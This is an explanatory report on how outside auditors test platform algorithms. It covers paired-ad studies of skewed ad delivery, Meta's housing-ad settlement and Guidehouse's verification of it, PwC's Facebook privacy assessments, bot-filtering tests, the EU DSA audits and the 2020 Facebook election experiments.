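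The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones. All six offered online degrees and, with one borderline exception, admitted more than half of their applicants, which limited the effect of location and academic qualifications. The team first used the same headline for both ads in each pair, with a campus photo or logo and no faces, to rule out wording and pictures as the cause of any skew. They ran every pair on two audiences, with the regions reversed in the second.

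The for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users in all six trials, and the difference was significant in five. The team then switched to ads like those the colleges ran, which often showed a Black student for the for-profit college and a white student for the public one. For Strayer University and Colorado State University, the gap grew from 7 to 11 percentage points. With these realistic ads, the skew was significant for all three pairs.

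Another test used private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. Black users made up 52% of the audience for DeVry University's ad and 44% of the audience for the public university's ad. The researchers concede that familiarity with a college's brand could also make an ad more relevant to some users, and that they could not completely remove that influence.

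### What paired ads cannot show

Paired ads are expensive. The 2019 study spent more than $8,500 on ads, and the 2021 study spent nearly $5,000 after several months of preparation. The platform can update its system at any time, and auditors must pay again to find out whether anything has changed.

The platform reports only totals, such as how many women or how many people in Charlotte saw an ad, so auditors cannot see which individuals the system considered or how it scored them. Only a few US states publish voter records that include race, so auditors often guess it from a person's surname and address. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) shows that wrong guesses hide skew. In one of its settings, about half the people whom the method labeled Black were not Black.

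For example, if an ad reaches 8.7% of the Black people on a balanced list and 11.3% of the white people, its audience is 43.5% Black, which is 6.5 points below the 50% expected for a neutral ad. If half the people labeled Black are really white and 15% of those labeled white are really Black, the auditor would measure a gap of only about 2.2 points and might dismiss it as chance. Imana and colleagues propose a correction, but it requires a good estimate of how often the labels are wrong.

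Auditors also depend on advertising tools that platforms can change or withdraw. They need these tools to upload lists of people, choose an objective and see results by region. Meta's *Bidding overview*, a guide for developers, notes that the company has merged its Reach setting with another called Impressions, so an auditor who repeated the 2021 comparison today might not be testing exactly the same thing. If Meta stopped reporting results by region, the voter-record method would no longer work on its platforms.

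Even a clear skew does not show what caused it inside the system. The test with invisible pictures showed that Facebook's software was probably reading images, but not what the software had learned from them or which data it had learned from. Meta says it also adjusts an ad's total value through a process called pacing, but outsiders cannot see those adjustments. The 2024 study recommends that platforms give researchers protected access to the outputs of their algorithms, which would at least let researchers examine the scores.

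### When an A/B test compares different people

Skewed delivery is also a problem for advertisers who want to learn from their own experiments. Facebook and Google offer A/B-testing tools for comparing ads, and marketing researchers increasingly use them to study how people respond to different messages. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues warn in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* that these studies do not truly assign ads to people at random.

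Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain divergent delivery, in which the people who see ad A in an A/B test may differ from those who see ad B. The testing tool first splits the audience at random into people who may see A and people who may see B. The delivery system then picks, within each half, the people it expects to respond to that half's ad, so only the first step is random.

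Braun and Schwartz observed skewed delivery in a 2018 test of recruitment ads for the city of Detroit, which reached 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2% of the audience for ads about working as a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of the audience for ads about working as a patrol officer. The researchers could see this difference because Facebook reported gender, but they could not see or correct for differences in the interests and habits that Facebook also used to choose the audience.

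Divergent delivery can even make the better ad appear worse. Braun and Schwartz illustrate this with a hypothetical example involving two kinds of users, "poets" and "quants". The table shows how many extra responses each ad produces per 100 people who see it.

| | Among poets | Among quants | Quants' share of viewers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words ad | 12 | 31 | 42% | 20 |
| Numbers ad | 8 | 29 | 74% | 24 |

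The words ad works better on both groups but loses the test, because the platform showed the numbers ad mostly to quants, who respond more to either ad. If quants had made up 57% of the viewers of both ads, the words ad would have won by 23 to 20. A holdout does not solve the problem. It can show how much each ad changed the behavior of the people chosen to see it, but the platform still chooses different people for each ad.

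Skewed delivery may not matter to an advertiser who just wants the most responses on Facebook, because the advertiser is buying the ad and its delivery together, but it matters to anyone who uses the results to conclude that one message is more persuasive. The American Marketing Association's research summary, *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025), mainly criticizes presenting such results as if they came from balanced experiments.

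Anyone reading a company's test results should therefore check what the company randomized and whom it compared. Copilot's developers randomly assigned each user to a model, so the two full groups were comparable. But a chatbot company that compared only the ratings users chose to leave could run into a similar problem. If one variant prompted more of its satisfied users to leave a rating, it would look better even if people liked both equally.

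### Applying the method to AI products

Auditors can easily run paired tests on chatbots. They can send the same request from two new accounts at the same time, changing one detail, such as the user's stated age, and compare the replies. They would need to repeat this many times because a chatbot's replies vary by chance. They could also buy paired ads in ChatGPT, if OpenAI's reports to advertisers gave enough detail about who saw them.

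It is much harder to test how a company chooses between versions of the chatbot itself. In a paired-ads test, the auditor writes both ads and the platform reports who saw each one, but in a chatbot A/B test the company creates the variants, assigns users to them and keeps the results. The auditor cannot choose which variant an account receives and usually won't know which one it got. If two accounts get different answers, the cause could be an A/B test, personalization or chance. Opening more accounts would help only if the auditor could tell from the replies which variant each account had.

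## The Meta housing-ad settlement and its paid reviewer

In 2022 Meta settled a US government lawsuit by agreeing to change how it delivers housing ads. It built software to bring the audience of each housing ad closer to the mix of people eligible to see it, and it paid an outside firm to check the results. In 2024 the firm confirmed that Meta was meeting all its targets. Independent researchers later found that the software reduced skew in who saw the ads, but that ads reached fewer people for the same money. The firm had not been asked to measure how many people the ads reached for the money spent.

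### How the settlement came about

In 2016, the news organization ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans and others from seeing their ads. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged the company in 2019 with housing discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. The case passed to the Justice Department, which filed a lawsuit and a settlement together on June 21, 2022. A judge approved the settlement six days later.

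The lawsuit covered both ad targeting and ad delivery. On delivery, the Justice Department relied on "disparate impact", the principle that a practice can be illegal if it affects protected groups differently, even if nobody intended it to. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, which the Justice Department's web page on the case describes as the maximum the law then allowed.

The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found users similar to their existing customers. It also required Meta to develop the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to reduce skew by sex and estimated race in the delivery of housing ads. The two sides still had to agree on the size of the reduction, or the settlement would lapse. They announced the targets in January 2023.

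### How the system measures skew

The targets depend on four terms, which *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) defines in full. An impression is one showing of an ad.

- The **eligible audience** is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days.
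- The **eligible ratio** is a group's share of all the ad impressions that the eligible audience received in those 30 days, from every advertiser.
- The **delivery ratio** is a group's share of the impressions of the ad being measured.
- The **variance** is half the sum of the gaps between the two ratios, ignoring whether each gap is positive or negative:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

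Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but men receive 0.4 of an ad's impressions and women receive 0.6. The variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%. To match the eligible ratio, Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men. (In statistics, "variance" means something else.)

The eligible ratio is calculated from past impressions, so heavy Facebook users count more than light users. If an eligible audience has 1,000 men who saw 20 ads each last month and 1,000 women who saw 30 each, the eligible ratios are 0.4 for men and 0.6 for women. An ad that gave women 60% of its impressions would then have a variance of zero, even though women are only half of the eligible audience.

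The formula also allows large relative skew against small groups. Suppose Black users have an eligible ratio of 15% but receive only 6% of an ad's impressions, and white users receive the difference. The variance is 9%, which is under the looser of the settlement's two thresholds, even though Black users received 60% less than their expected share.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but does not record their race. It estimates race from surname and postal area, and adds random noise to the totals to prevent anyone from working out an individual's race.

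### How the system reduces skew

Once an advertiser declares that an ad is for housing, the VRS measures the ad's variance at intervals while it runs. It then scales the bid up or down in each auction to bring the audience closer to the eligible ratio. A machine-learning model determines the direction from the latest variance and a numerical summary of the person who might see the ad. The summary does not state that person's sex or race. The advertiser never learns how the VRS changed its bids.

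In the earlier auction example, the logging company's job ad was worth 7 cents for a man and 3 cents for a woman, and it won 70% of the auctions for men and 30% of those for women. If such a system cut the $2 bid by a third for men and doubled it for women, the ad would be worth 5 cents for both and would win half of the auctions for each group. The example simplifies the VRS, whose model must predict which adjustment will help without data on which users are men.

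### The targets and the results

The settlement sets targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at or below a threshold. It does not limit the variance of any single ad. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed the same. The table compares the final targets with the results for May to August 2024. The results come from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the fifth report by Guidehouse, the firm that reviewed Meta's compliance.

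| Variance | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat all eight targets, but about one in six housing ads with at least 300 impressions still had a variance by race above 10%. The settlement would have allowed almost one in five.

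### What Guidehouse could check

The consulting firm Guidehouse was a hired auditor, but it had some protections that hired auditors often lack. Meta proposed the firm and paid its fees, but the Justice Department had to consent. If the two sides had disagreed, a court would have chosen the reviewer. Neither side could propose a firm that had already worked for it on the case, and candidates had to disclose other work for either side in the previous five years.

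Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse a table with a row for each housing ad that had received at least 300 impressions. Each row listed the ad's dates, the past impressions of its eligible audience by sex and estimated race, the ad's own impressions by the same groups, and Meta's figure for the variance. Guidehouse applied the formula to each row and calculated coverage. Its results for mid-2024 matched Meta's exactly.

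The review went beyond this recalculation, although Imana and colleagues describe it as little more than that. Guidehouse also created 10 million imaginary users and 10,000 imaginary housing ads to test Meta's procedures. Meta measures an eligible audience from a sample of about 6,000 people, so Guidehouse had Meta draw 30 samples for each imaginary ad and compared them with its own random samples. The two sets of samples had almost the same mix of sexes and races. Guidehouse also used the imaginary users to check how Meta estimated race and added up impressions.

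Guidehouse also checked the real data for problems. For 1.67% of ads, the total impressions counted by sex differed by more than 20% from the total counted by race, mainly because Meta could not classify some users. Guidehouse recalculated coverage as if every ad with a large discrepancy or a very small sample had failed. For ads with at least 300 impressions, coverage by race at the 10% threshold fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the 80.1% target.

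These checks give good reason to trust Meta's arithmetic, but less reason to trust the data behind it. Guidehouse had no privileged access to Meta's internal data and ran no ads of its own. If Meta's software had recorded 100 of an ad's 1,000 impressions as going to men when they had gone to women, Guidehouse would have received the wrong count, put it into the right formula and agreed with Meta's answer. The imaginary data could not reveal such an error, because Guidehouse had made up the impressions itself.

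Guidehouse could ask Meta for more information, and a court could settle any dispute over a request. But the settlement entitled Guidehouse only to what it needed to verify the agreed metrics. No metric included the price of reaching each person, so Guidehouse received no cost figures. More access under the same terms would have strengthened the verification of those metrics without extending it to anything else.

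An auditor can therefore confirm that a company has met a metric without testing whether the metric is the right one. An auditor hired to check a chatbot could likewise verify that 95% of conversations passed the company's test for flattery, even if the test missed most of the flattery that users encountered.

### An independent test with $20 ads

Imana and colleagues adapted the paired-ads method to test what Guidehouse had not. They ran two copies of the same ad and declared only one as a housing ad, which turned the VRS on for that copy alone. Meta prohibits undeclared housing ads, so the researchers instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services.

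The researchers ran each ad on three sets of audiences to measure race and three to measure sex, which made 36 pairs. Each copy had a budget of $20, ran for 24 hours and received about 1,500 impressions on average. The audiences were lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. As in earlier audits, the researchers inferred race from the region where people saw the ad.

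The VRS clearly reduced skew by race. In all 18 comparisons, variance by race was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it, and in 15 it fell below 5%. Skew by sex was smaller to begin with, as 15 of the 18 ads had a variance below 5% even without the VRS.

The researchers could not see the eligible ratios that Meta used, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads with the VRS turned on. This is somewhat circular, since ads tend to be close to their own average. But the estimate, 42% Black and 58% white, was very close to the 43% and 57% among the real accounts that Meta had matched to the voter lists. The exact variances are uncertain, but the large drop in racial skew is unlikely to be a product of the estimate.

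The ads with the VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average and cost 12.02% more per person reached. Because the budgets were equal, these figures largely measure the same loss. Imana and colleagues conclude that Meta passed the cost of reducing skew to advertisers and that fewer people saw the ads as a result.

The size of that loss is less certain than its direction. The VRS took a few hours to have an effect, so it was inactive for part of each one-day test. A campaign that spends thousands of dollars over several weeks may fare better or worse. The researchers also showed the two copies to different people so that the copies would not compete with each other, but this means the copies may have faced different rival ads. Repeating the test on three sets of audiences reduces that problem but does not remove it.

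#### Job and credit ads

Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, without binding targets. The researchers tested this by declaring the hair-product ad as a job ad and then as a credit ad, using three audiences for each label. Black users made up 55–60% of the audience under these labels, compared with 43–44% under the housing label and 60–65% with no label. The estimated variance stayed above 10%.

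The hair-product ad shows that the VRS's effect can depend heavily on the label, but one ad can't establish how the VRS treats job ads in general. Meta has not published the targets it uses outside housing, and Guidehouse's reviews covered only housing ads.

#### A cheaper way to reduce skew

The loss of reach may be avoidable. In 36 further comparisons, the researchers replaced a single $20 campaign with four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of these, the four campaigns reached more people in each group than the VRS did, at a lower cost per person.

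Landlords could not split their budgets this way themselves, because they often don't know the race of the people they advertise to, and Meta does not let housing advertisers target by sex. Meta would have to do it for them, using the estimates of race it already makes. Equal budgets would not always produce equal audiences. Imana and colleagues present the method as evidence that better designs exist, not as a finished replacement.

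### Three gaps in the metric

The settlement measures variance using impressions instead of people. Suppose the eligible audience is half men and half women, and an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Both groups have received 100 impressions, so the variance is zero, even though 100 men and only one woman have seen the ad. The terms would allow this extreme case, but the researchers did not find Meta doing anything like it. They recommend measuring variance by the number of people reached.

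Coverage gives every ad above the minimum size the same weight, however many impressions it receives, so Meta could in principle meet its targets by correcting small ads and leaving the largest alone. The target for race lets 19% of larger ads miss the 10% threshold. Imana and colleagues examined 32,867 political ads that ran in the United States in 2024 and received 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19% of these ads had 78.9% of the impressions, while a random 19% would have had about 19%.

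The 78.9% illustrates what the terms permit. It depends on the assumption that housing ads vary in size as much as political ads do, and nothing in the study suggests that Meta left out large ads. Guidehouse's figures are slight evidence that it didn't, since coverage was higher among ads with more than 1,000 impressions than among all ads with at least 300. But the over-1,000 category groups an ad with 1,001 impressions with one that has 10 million. Guidehouse had the number of impressions for every ad, so it could have calculated the share of all impressions that came from ads that missed the threshold, but its 2024 report does not give that figure.

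The settlement also permits levelling down, which means making groups more equal by giving the better-off group less and the other group no more. In the logging example, the system could cut the bid for men by two-thirds and leave the bid for women unchanged. The ad would then be worth 3 cents for everyone and win 30% of the auctions for each sex. Its audience would be balanced, but no more women would see it than before, and far fewer men would.

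Unlike the other two gaps, levelling down appeared in the experiments. The researchers made six comparisons using the hair-product ad, three by race and three by sex. In four of them, both groups saw the ad less when the VRS was on. In a fifth, one group's exposure fell substantially without a matching gain for the other. These tests were small and used one ad, which the researchers had chosen because they expected it to skew, so the results show that levelling down can happen but not how common it is among real housing ads.

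### The case for the system

The Justice Department said in January 2023 that the VRS would "substantially reduce" the gap between eligible and actual audiences. It emphasized that the system would operate on all housing ads across Meta's platforms and that Meta had to meet its targets in stages. Researchers had demonstrated skewed delivery for years but could not make Meta change it. The settlement required Meta to change it within months, under a court order, and avoided a trial that might have lasted years and that the government might have lost.

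Meta defends its approach partly on privacy grounds, having proposed to use sex and estimated race only in aggregate so that it could reduce skew without building a permanent record of each user's race. This approach also made the system harder to check, because outsiders who find a discrepancy cannot easily tell whether it comes from biased delivery or from the random noise. Meta's public description of the VRS does not say how much noise the system adds. Imana and colleagues question how much protection the noise provides, because anyone who knows a person's surname and zip code can make the same estimate of race with a public method.

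The independent tests support the Department's main prediction, at least for race. A government could reasonably decide that a fairer audience is worth a 10% loss of reach, just as it makes landlords bear other costs of complying with housing law. But it would need to know the loss to make that decision openly, and the settlement did not require Meta to report it.

### After June 2026

The settlement was due to end on June 27, 2026, four years after the court approved it. By early December there was no public sign that the two sides had extended it or ended it early. If it expired on schedule, the settlement no longer requires Meta to run the VRS, meet the targets, pay a reviewer or keep the data it gave Guidehouse, but the Fair Housing Act still applies.

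Public reporting seems to have stopped well before then. In December 2025, the Justice Department's case page still listed only five reviews by Guidehouse, the last updated in December 2024. On the four-month schedule, three more should have followed over the next year. Guidehouse may have delivered them privately, since the settlement required it to send its findings to Meta and the Department but did not require anyone to publish them.

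The Department's priorities had also changed. *Discrimination cases unravel as Trump scraps core civil rights tenet* (Mark and Meckler, 2025) reports that the administration was dropping cases and undoing settlements that relied on disparate impact. The case against Meta relied partly on disparate impact, but there is no evidence that the administration withdrew from the Meta settlement.

The limits on ad targeting have lasted longer. In November 2026, Meta's advertising policy, *Discriminatory Practices*, still required US advertisers to declare housing, job and financial ads and use only approved targeting. Meta's developer guide, *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, bars these advertisers from targeting people by sex or zip code and from using lookalike audiences. Many of these limits began with a separate 2019 settlement between Facebook and the National Fair Housing Alliance,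 a civil rights group.

Neither document mentions the VRS. Any advertiser can check the targeting limits by trying to select women only for a housing ad, but the advertising tools do not show whether Meta is still adjusting the bids. Researchers could find out by rerunning Imana and colleagues' ad pairs. If the copy declared as housing now reaches the same skewed audience as the undeclared copy, Meta has probably turned off or weakened the system.

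## Audits that relied on data supplied by the company

Guidehouse could check Meta's arithmetic on housing ads, but Meta supplied the numbers. Other outside reviewers have also depended on company evidence. The table compares four examples: an accounting firm's reviews of Facebook's privacy controls, bot filtering by firms that advertisers pay, the yearly audits that EU law requires of large platforms, and a study of the 2020 US election by academics working with Meta.

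| Review | Who set the scope | Main evidence | Who paid | Who exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's privacy controls | A government order set the subject, and Facebook wrote the criteria | Staff interviews and observation | Facebook | Journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee |
| Bot filtering | The filtering firms, under industry standards | The firms' own detection tools | Advertisers, websites and ad platforms | An outside firm with records of known bots |
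| EU platform audits | EU law set the subject, and platforms defined many of the terms | Company records, interviews and sample tests | The platforms | Regulators, campaigners and academics |
| 2020 election study | Meta and the academics | Meta's data and user surveys | Meta | Academics outside the project |

### PwC's reviews of Facebook's privacy controls

In 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Facebook to set up a "comprehensive privacy program", after finding that it had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly shared it. The order also required an independent assessment of the program every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to carry out the assessments. According to EPIC, a US privacy group that sued for their release, PwC interviewed Facebook's employees and observed its controls in operation. In 2013, 2015 and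 2017, PwC concluded that the controls were effective enough to give "reasonable assurance" that they protected users' information.

The last two assessments covered the years of the Cambridge Analytica affair. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, built a survey app that collected data on its roughly 270,000 users and on their Facebook friends, who had not agreed to it. Kogan passed the data, which covered up to 87 million people, to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook discovered the transfer during the period covered by the 2017 assessment, but most of the public first learned of it from the press in March 2018.

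One control that PwC described shows how the assessments could miss this. Facebook required developers to accept its data policies before getting nonpublic data. PwC could confirm that the rule existed and that developers had accepted it, but Kogan could accept the rule and then break it. To catch that, an auditor would have had to sample apps and trace what their developers did with the data. Facebook's own platform had given the app the friends' data, though PwC might fairly say that Kogan sold it outside Facebook's systems and that "reasonable assurance" is not a guarantee.

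The type of review also made such a discovery unlikely. Gray (2018) explains in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* that Facebook and Google both chose an "attestation", which starts from what the company's managers assert about their own program. Gray, who had worked at the FTC, quotes a security expert who compares a similar kind of certification to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. In another expert's example, an assessor checks that the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, whereas an auditor tries to set a weak one and sees whether the system accepts it.

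The FTC received the assessments and could have asked for more information. In 2015, it questioned whether PwC had considered the companies Facebook had bought, because PwC had excluded "any independently operated affiliates". It raised similar concerns in 2017. EPIC concluded from the correspondence that the FTC accepted the replies without further inquiry.

In 2019, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and imposed a stricter order. The agency gained the power to approve and remove the assessor, who could no longer rely mainly on management's assertions. PwC's last assessment under the old order was already more critical, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* describes a later assessment under the new order that also found faults. The stricter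 terms may have helped reveal those faults, but by then any assessor would also have known that people would scrutinize the results.

### Firms paid to filter out bots

Advertisers don't want to pay for ads shown to bots (automated programs) instead of people. Firms such as DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science (IAS) and HUMAN Security sell tools meant to recognize bots, in some cases before an advertiser bids to show an ad. Some advertisers spend millions of dollars a year on this filtering, but they usually can't check its accuracy because they don't know which visitors were really bots.

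Adalytics, a company that analyzes ad data for advertisers, avoided this problem in *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* (2025) by obtaining records from three sets of bots that crawl the web for harmless purposes such as research and security. The bots had visited more than two million websites over more than seven years and recorded the ads they received. Every visitor in the data was a bot, so any tool that labeled one as human was wrong.

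Some of the bots were easy to recognize because they ran from known data centers and declared themselves in the user agent, a short text that a browser sends to each website. Even so, a tool that IAS provides to websites labeled these bots as human 17% of the time. Laura Edelson, one of the researchers who had studied Facebook's Ad Library, reviewed the findings. In PPC Land's *Bot traffic costing advertisers billions as fraud detection fails, investigation reveals*, she compares recognizing declared bots to telling a person from a sock puppet with a sign that reads "I am a sock puppet". The tool labeled undeclared bots as human 77% of the time, and it sometimes labeled the same visit as both human and bot.

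Adalytics also found that US Navy ads had reached declared bots, although the ads' code referred to DoubleVerify's bot-avoidance product. Sometimes a firm correctly identified a bot and the website showed it an ad anyway, so detection was not enough unless someone acted on the result.

DoubleVerify disputed the report and sued Adalytics in May 2025. It argued that it removes known bots from the count after an ad has run, so advertisers do not pay for them. AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* includes other explanations from ad companies, such as missing user-agent data. One DoubleVerify customer showed AdExchanger log files in which the user agent identified the visitor as a bot. But those files covered ads that had already run, so they don't show what DoubleVerify could see before the bid.

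The bots' records show that the ads appeared, but not who paid for them. Adalytics says that some advertisers' logs and invoices suggested they had been billed for ads shown to declared bots. Settling the dispute would require matching individual ads to final invoices and any refunds across many companies. The 17% and 77% figures also don't show how much advertising money goes to bots in general, because the three sets of bots are not a random sample of web traffic. Adalytics also makes its money from advertisers who want this kind of scrutiny.

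The method is still good because it tests the auditor on cases whose answers are already known. PwC's interviews at Facebook included no such test.

### Yearly audits under EU law

Article 37 of the DSA requires every very large platform and search engine to hire an outside auditor each year to assess its compliance with the law's main duties, including those on advertising, recommendations and risks to society. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) lists the main rules meant to protect the auditor's independence: the fee cannot depend on the result, the auditor cannot have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, and no firm can audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must also give the auditor the data needed for the audit.

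The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which the platforms published in late 2024. Auditors can give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first round with the second, which covered 23 services. Positive opinions on individual duties rose from 72% to 79% and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%, but 19 of the 23 services received a negative opinion overall.

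These results are compatible because a service can fail overall because of only a few duties. For example, a platform that fails 6% of its 80 duties fails about five. KPMG's comparison includes its own audits. The higher share of positive opinions could mean that platforms improved, auditors became more lenient, or auditors tested different things.

#### Who defines compliance

Many terms in the DSA, such as "timely" and "frequently", are open to interpretation. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) gives EY's audit of Facebook as an example. EY had agreed with Meta not to give opinions on how to interpret the law, and it generally used the law's own wording or Meta's definitions as its criteria. Meta defined a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours, and "frequently" posting illegal content as committing seven violations in a year. EY could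 check whether Meta met these standards, but Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of them too weak.

Facebook has a duty to offer users a feed that is not based on profiling. Campaigners complained that its version of this option was not "sticky", meaning that a user's choice did not last. An auditor who checked only whether the option exists would pass it, but might not after checking whether users can effectively choose it. EY's report did not mention the problem.

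The auditors also tested less than they could have. Holznagel found little sign that they had used dummy accounts, tried different routes through an app or run large experiments. Zornetta found that most relied heavily on the platforms' own processes and documents. The auditors tested samples of individual decisions but seldom compared a platform's transparency report with the public database where it must record its moderation decisions.

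#### What the auditors did not judge

For 14 of Facebook's duties, EY gave no opinion because the European Commission was already investigating them. An industry group that includes the large accounting firms had advised auditors to do this in many such cases, reasoning that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen. Holznagel sees no legal basis for omitting these opinions and points out that EY said Facebook had cooperated fully. The public therefore gets no audit opinion on the duties where a violation may be most likely.

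The consulting firm FTI, by contrast, gave opinions on duties the Commission was investigating when it audited X. It was the only first-round auditor to issue negative opinions on the management of risks to society. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on the duties under investigation, citing the investigation, and then hired another firm, BDO. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that BDO followed the industry group's advice and withheld its opinion where the Commission was investigating.

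Albert suspects that X wanted a more deferential auditor. The timing supports this suspicion but doesn't prove it, because companies also change auditors for ordinary reasons, and some audit laws require them to. Whatever X's motive, the rules allowed it to replace a critical auditor after one year.

FTI's tougher approach did not always produce the right answer. FTI reviewed X's internal processes and found that X complied with its duty to give researchers access to public data. The Commission had already reached the opposite preliminary view, and it later fined X partly for breaching that duty. An auditor could have tested compliance from outside by having researchers apply for access and checking what they received.

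EY stated in its report on YouTube that it gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", which is the most important gap for anyone interested in optimization. Holznagel found similar statements in the other EY audits and in reports by KPMG and Deloitte. The auditors examined some code and documentation, for instance to check that YouTube had disclosed the main factors behind its recommendations, but they did not say whether the recommendation system worked as intended or how it affected users.

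Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, trace this weakness to methods from financial auditing, which check whether a control works at the time of the examination. That is reasonable for an approval process that rarely changes, but a recommendation system keeps changing as it learns from users. Company explanations can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. They propose that auditors create simulated users and observe what the system shows them over time.

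The third round of audits was still coming out in early December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that FTI found Pornhub noncompliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row and rejected the company's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks. So an auditor can criticize the company that hired it and keep the job. OpenAI will have to commission these audits too, now that ChatGPT's search function falls under the same rules.

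### The 2020 election study

In 2020, Meta, then called Facebook, began a project with 17 outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected the US presidential election. The academics could change what consenting users saw and measure the effects, which no outsider had been able to do at this scale. In one experiment, the team randomly assigned some users to a feed that showed the newest posts first, while others kept the usual algorithmic feed. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020, with about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. The team combined surveys of the participants with Meta's records of what they saw and did.

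The newest-first feed changed people's experience a great deal. They spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. But after three months, the researchers found no significant effect on polarization, political knowledge or other main attitudes. In other experiments in the project, removing reshared posts, reducing posts from like-minded sources or hiding political ads did not detectably change polarization either.

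The experiments changed some users' feeds for three months while everyone else in the country continued as before, so they could not measure how years of algorithmic feeds had affected politics as a whole. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, went beyond what the experiments could show when he presented the first results as further evidence that key features of Meta's platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarization.

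#### "Independence by permission"

Meta paid for the research but did not pay the academics, who had the final say over the papers' conclusions. The academics published their plans in advance, so they could not quietly drop unwelcome results. These safeguards were stronger than those in most audits that companies commission. But for privacy reasons, Meta's employees handled the raw data, and the academics worked with data that did not identify users.

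Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, served as the project's outside observer. In a 2023 article in *Science*, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model. The academics relied on Meta's staff to explain the company's systems and data, so they had to know what to ask.

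#### The feed that changed during the experiment

A year later, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that readers might seriously misinterpret the newest-first experiment. Around the start of November 2020, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed to reduce the spread of false claims about the election. According to University College Dublin, where one of the critics works, these "break glass" changes cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%. They were in force for more than half of the experiment, and Meta had reversed them by March 2021.

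Suppose, as a made-up example, that 40 of every 1,000 posts in a newest-first feed come from untrustworthy sources, compared with 32 in Facebook's usual algorithmic feed, a reduction of 20%. If emergency changes cut the 32 to 24, an experiment run at that time would show a 40% reduction. Readers might credit the usual algorithm with the whole reduction, even though half of it was due to temporary measures.

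Random assignment does not prevent this error, because it cannot show that the algorithm in the comparison was the one people normally use. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the 2023 paper did not account for the changes and may therefore have led readers to conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm reduces political misinformation.

In the original study's defense, it measured the feeds as they were during the election, and the researchers had cautioned that the results came from an unusual political period. Meta had also said publicly in 2020 that it had emergency measures for the election. But readers could not learn from that general caution that the company had changed one side of the comparison partway through. Publishing a dated list of changes to the feed with the results would have disclosed this.

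The critique is strongest against the findings on what people saw. It does not show that the ordinary feed increases polarization. The emergency changes might have hidden such an effect by making the algorithmic feed calmer, or there might have been no effect.

### An experiment without the platforms' permission

Researchers have since found a way to change people's feeds without the platforms' help. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), participants installed a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Reddit and X. When a platform sent a batch of posts to the browser, the extension passed the top 30 to 50 to the researchers' server. The server reordered, removed or added posts, and the participant saw the new version.

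In a six-month experiment around the 2024 US election, the researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. Two of these promoted posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one also demoted insults and outrage. Two others replaced some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes or were likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. The fifth added news from credible sources.

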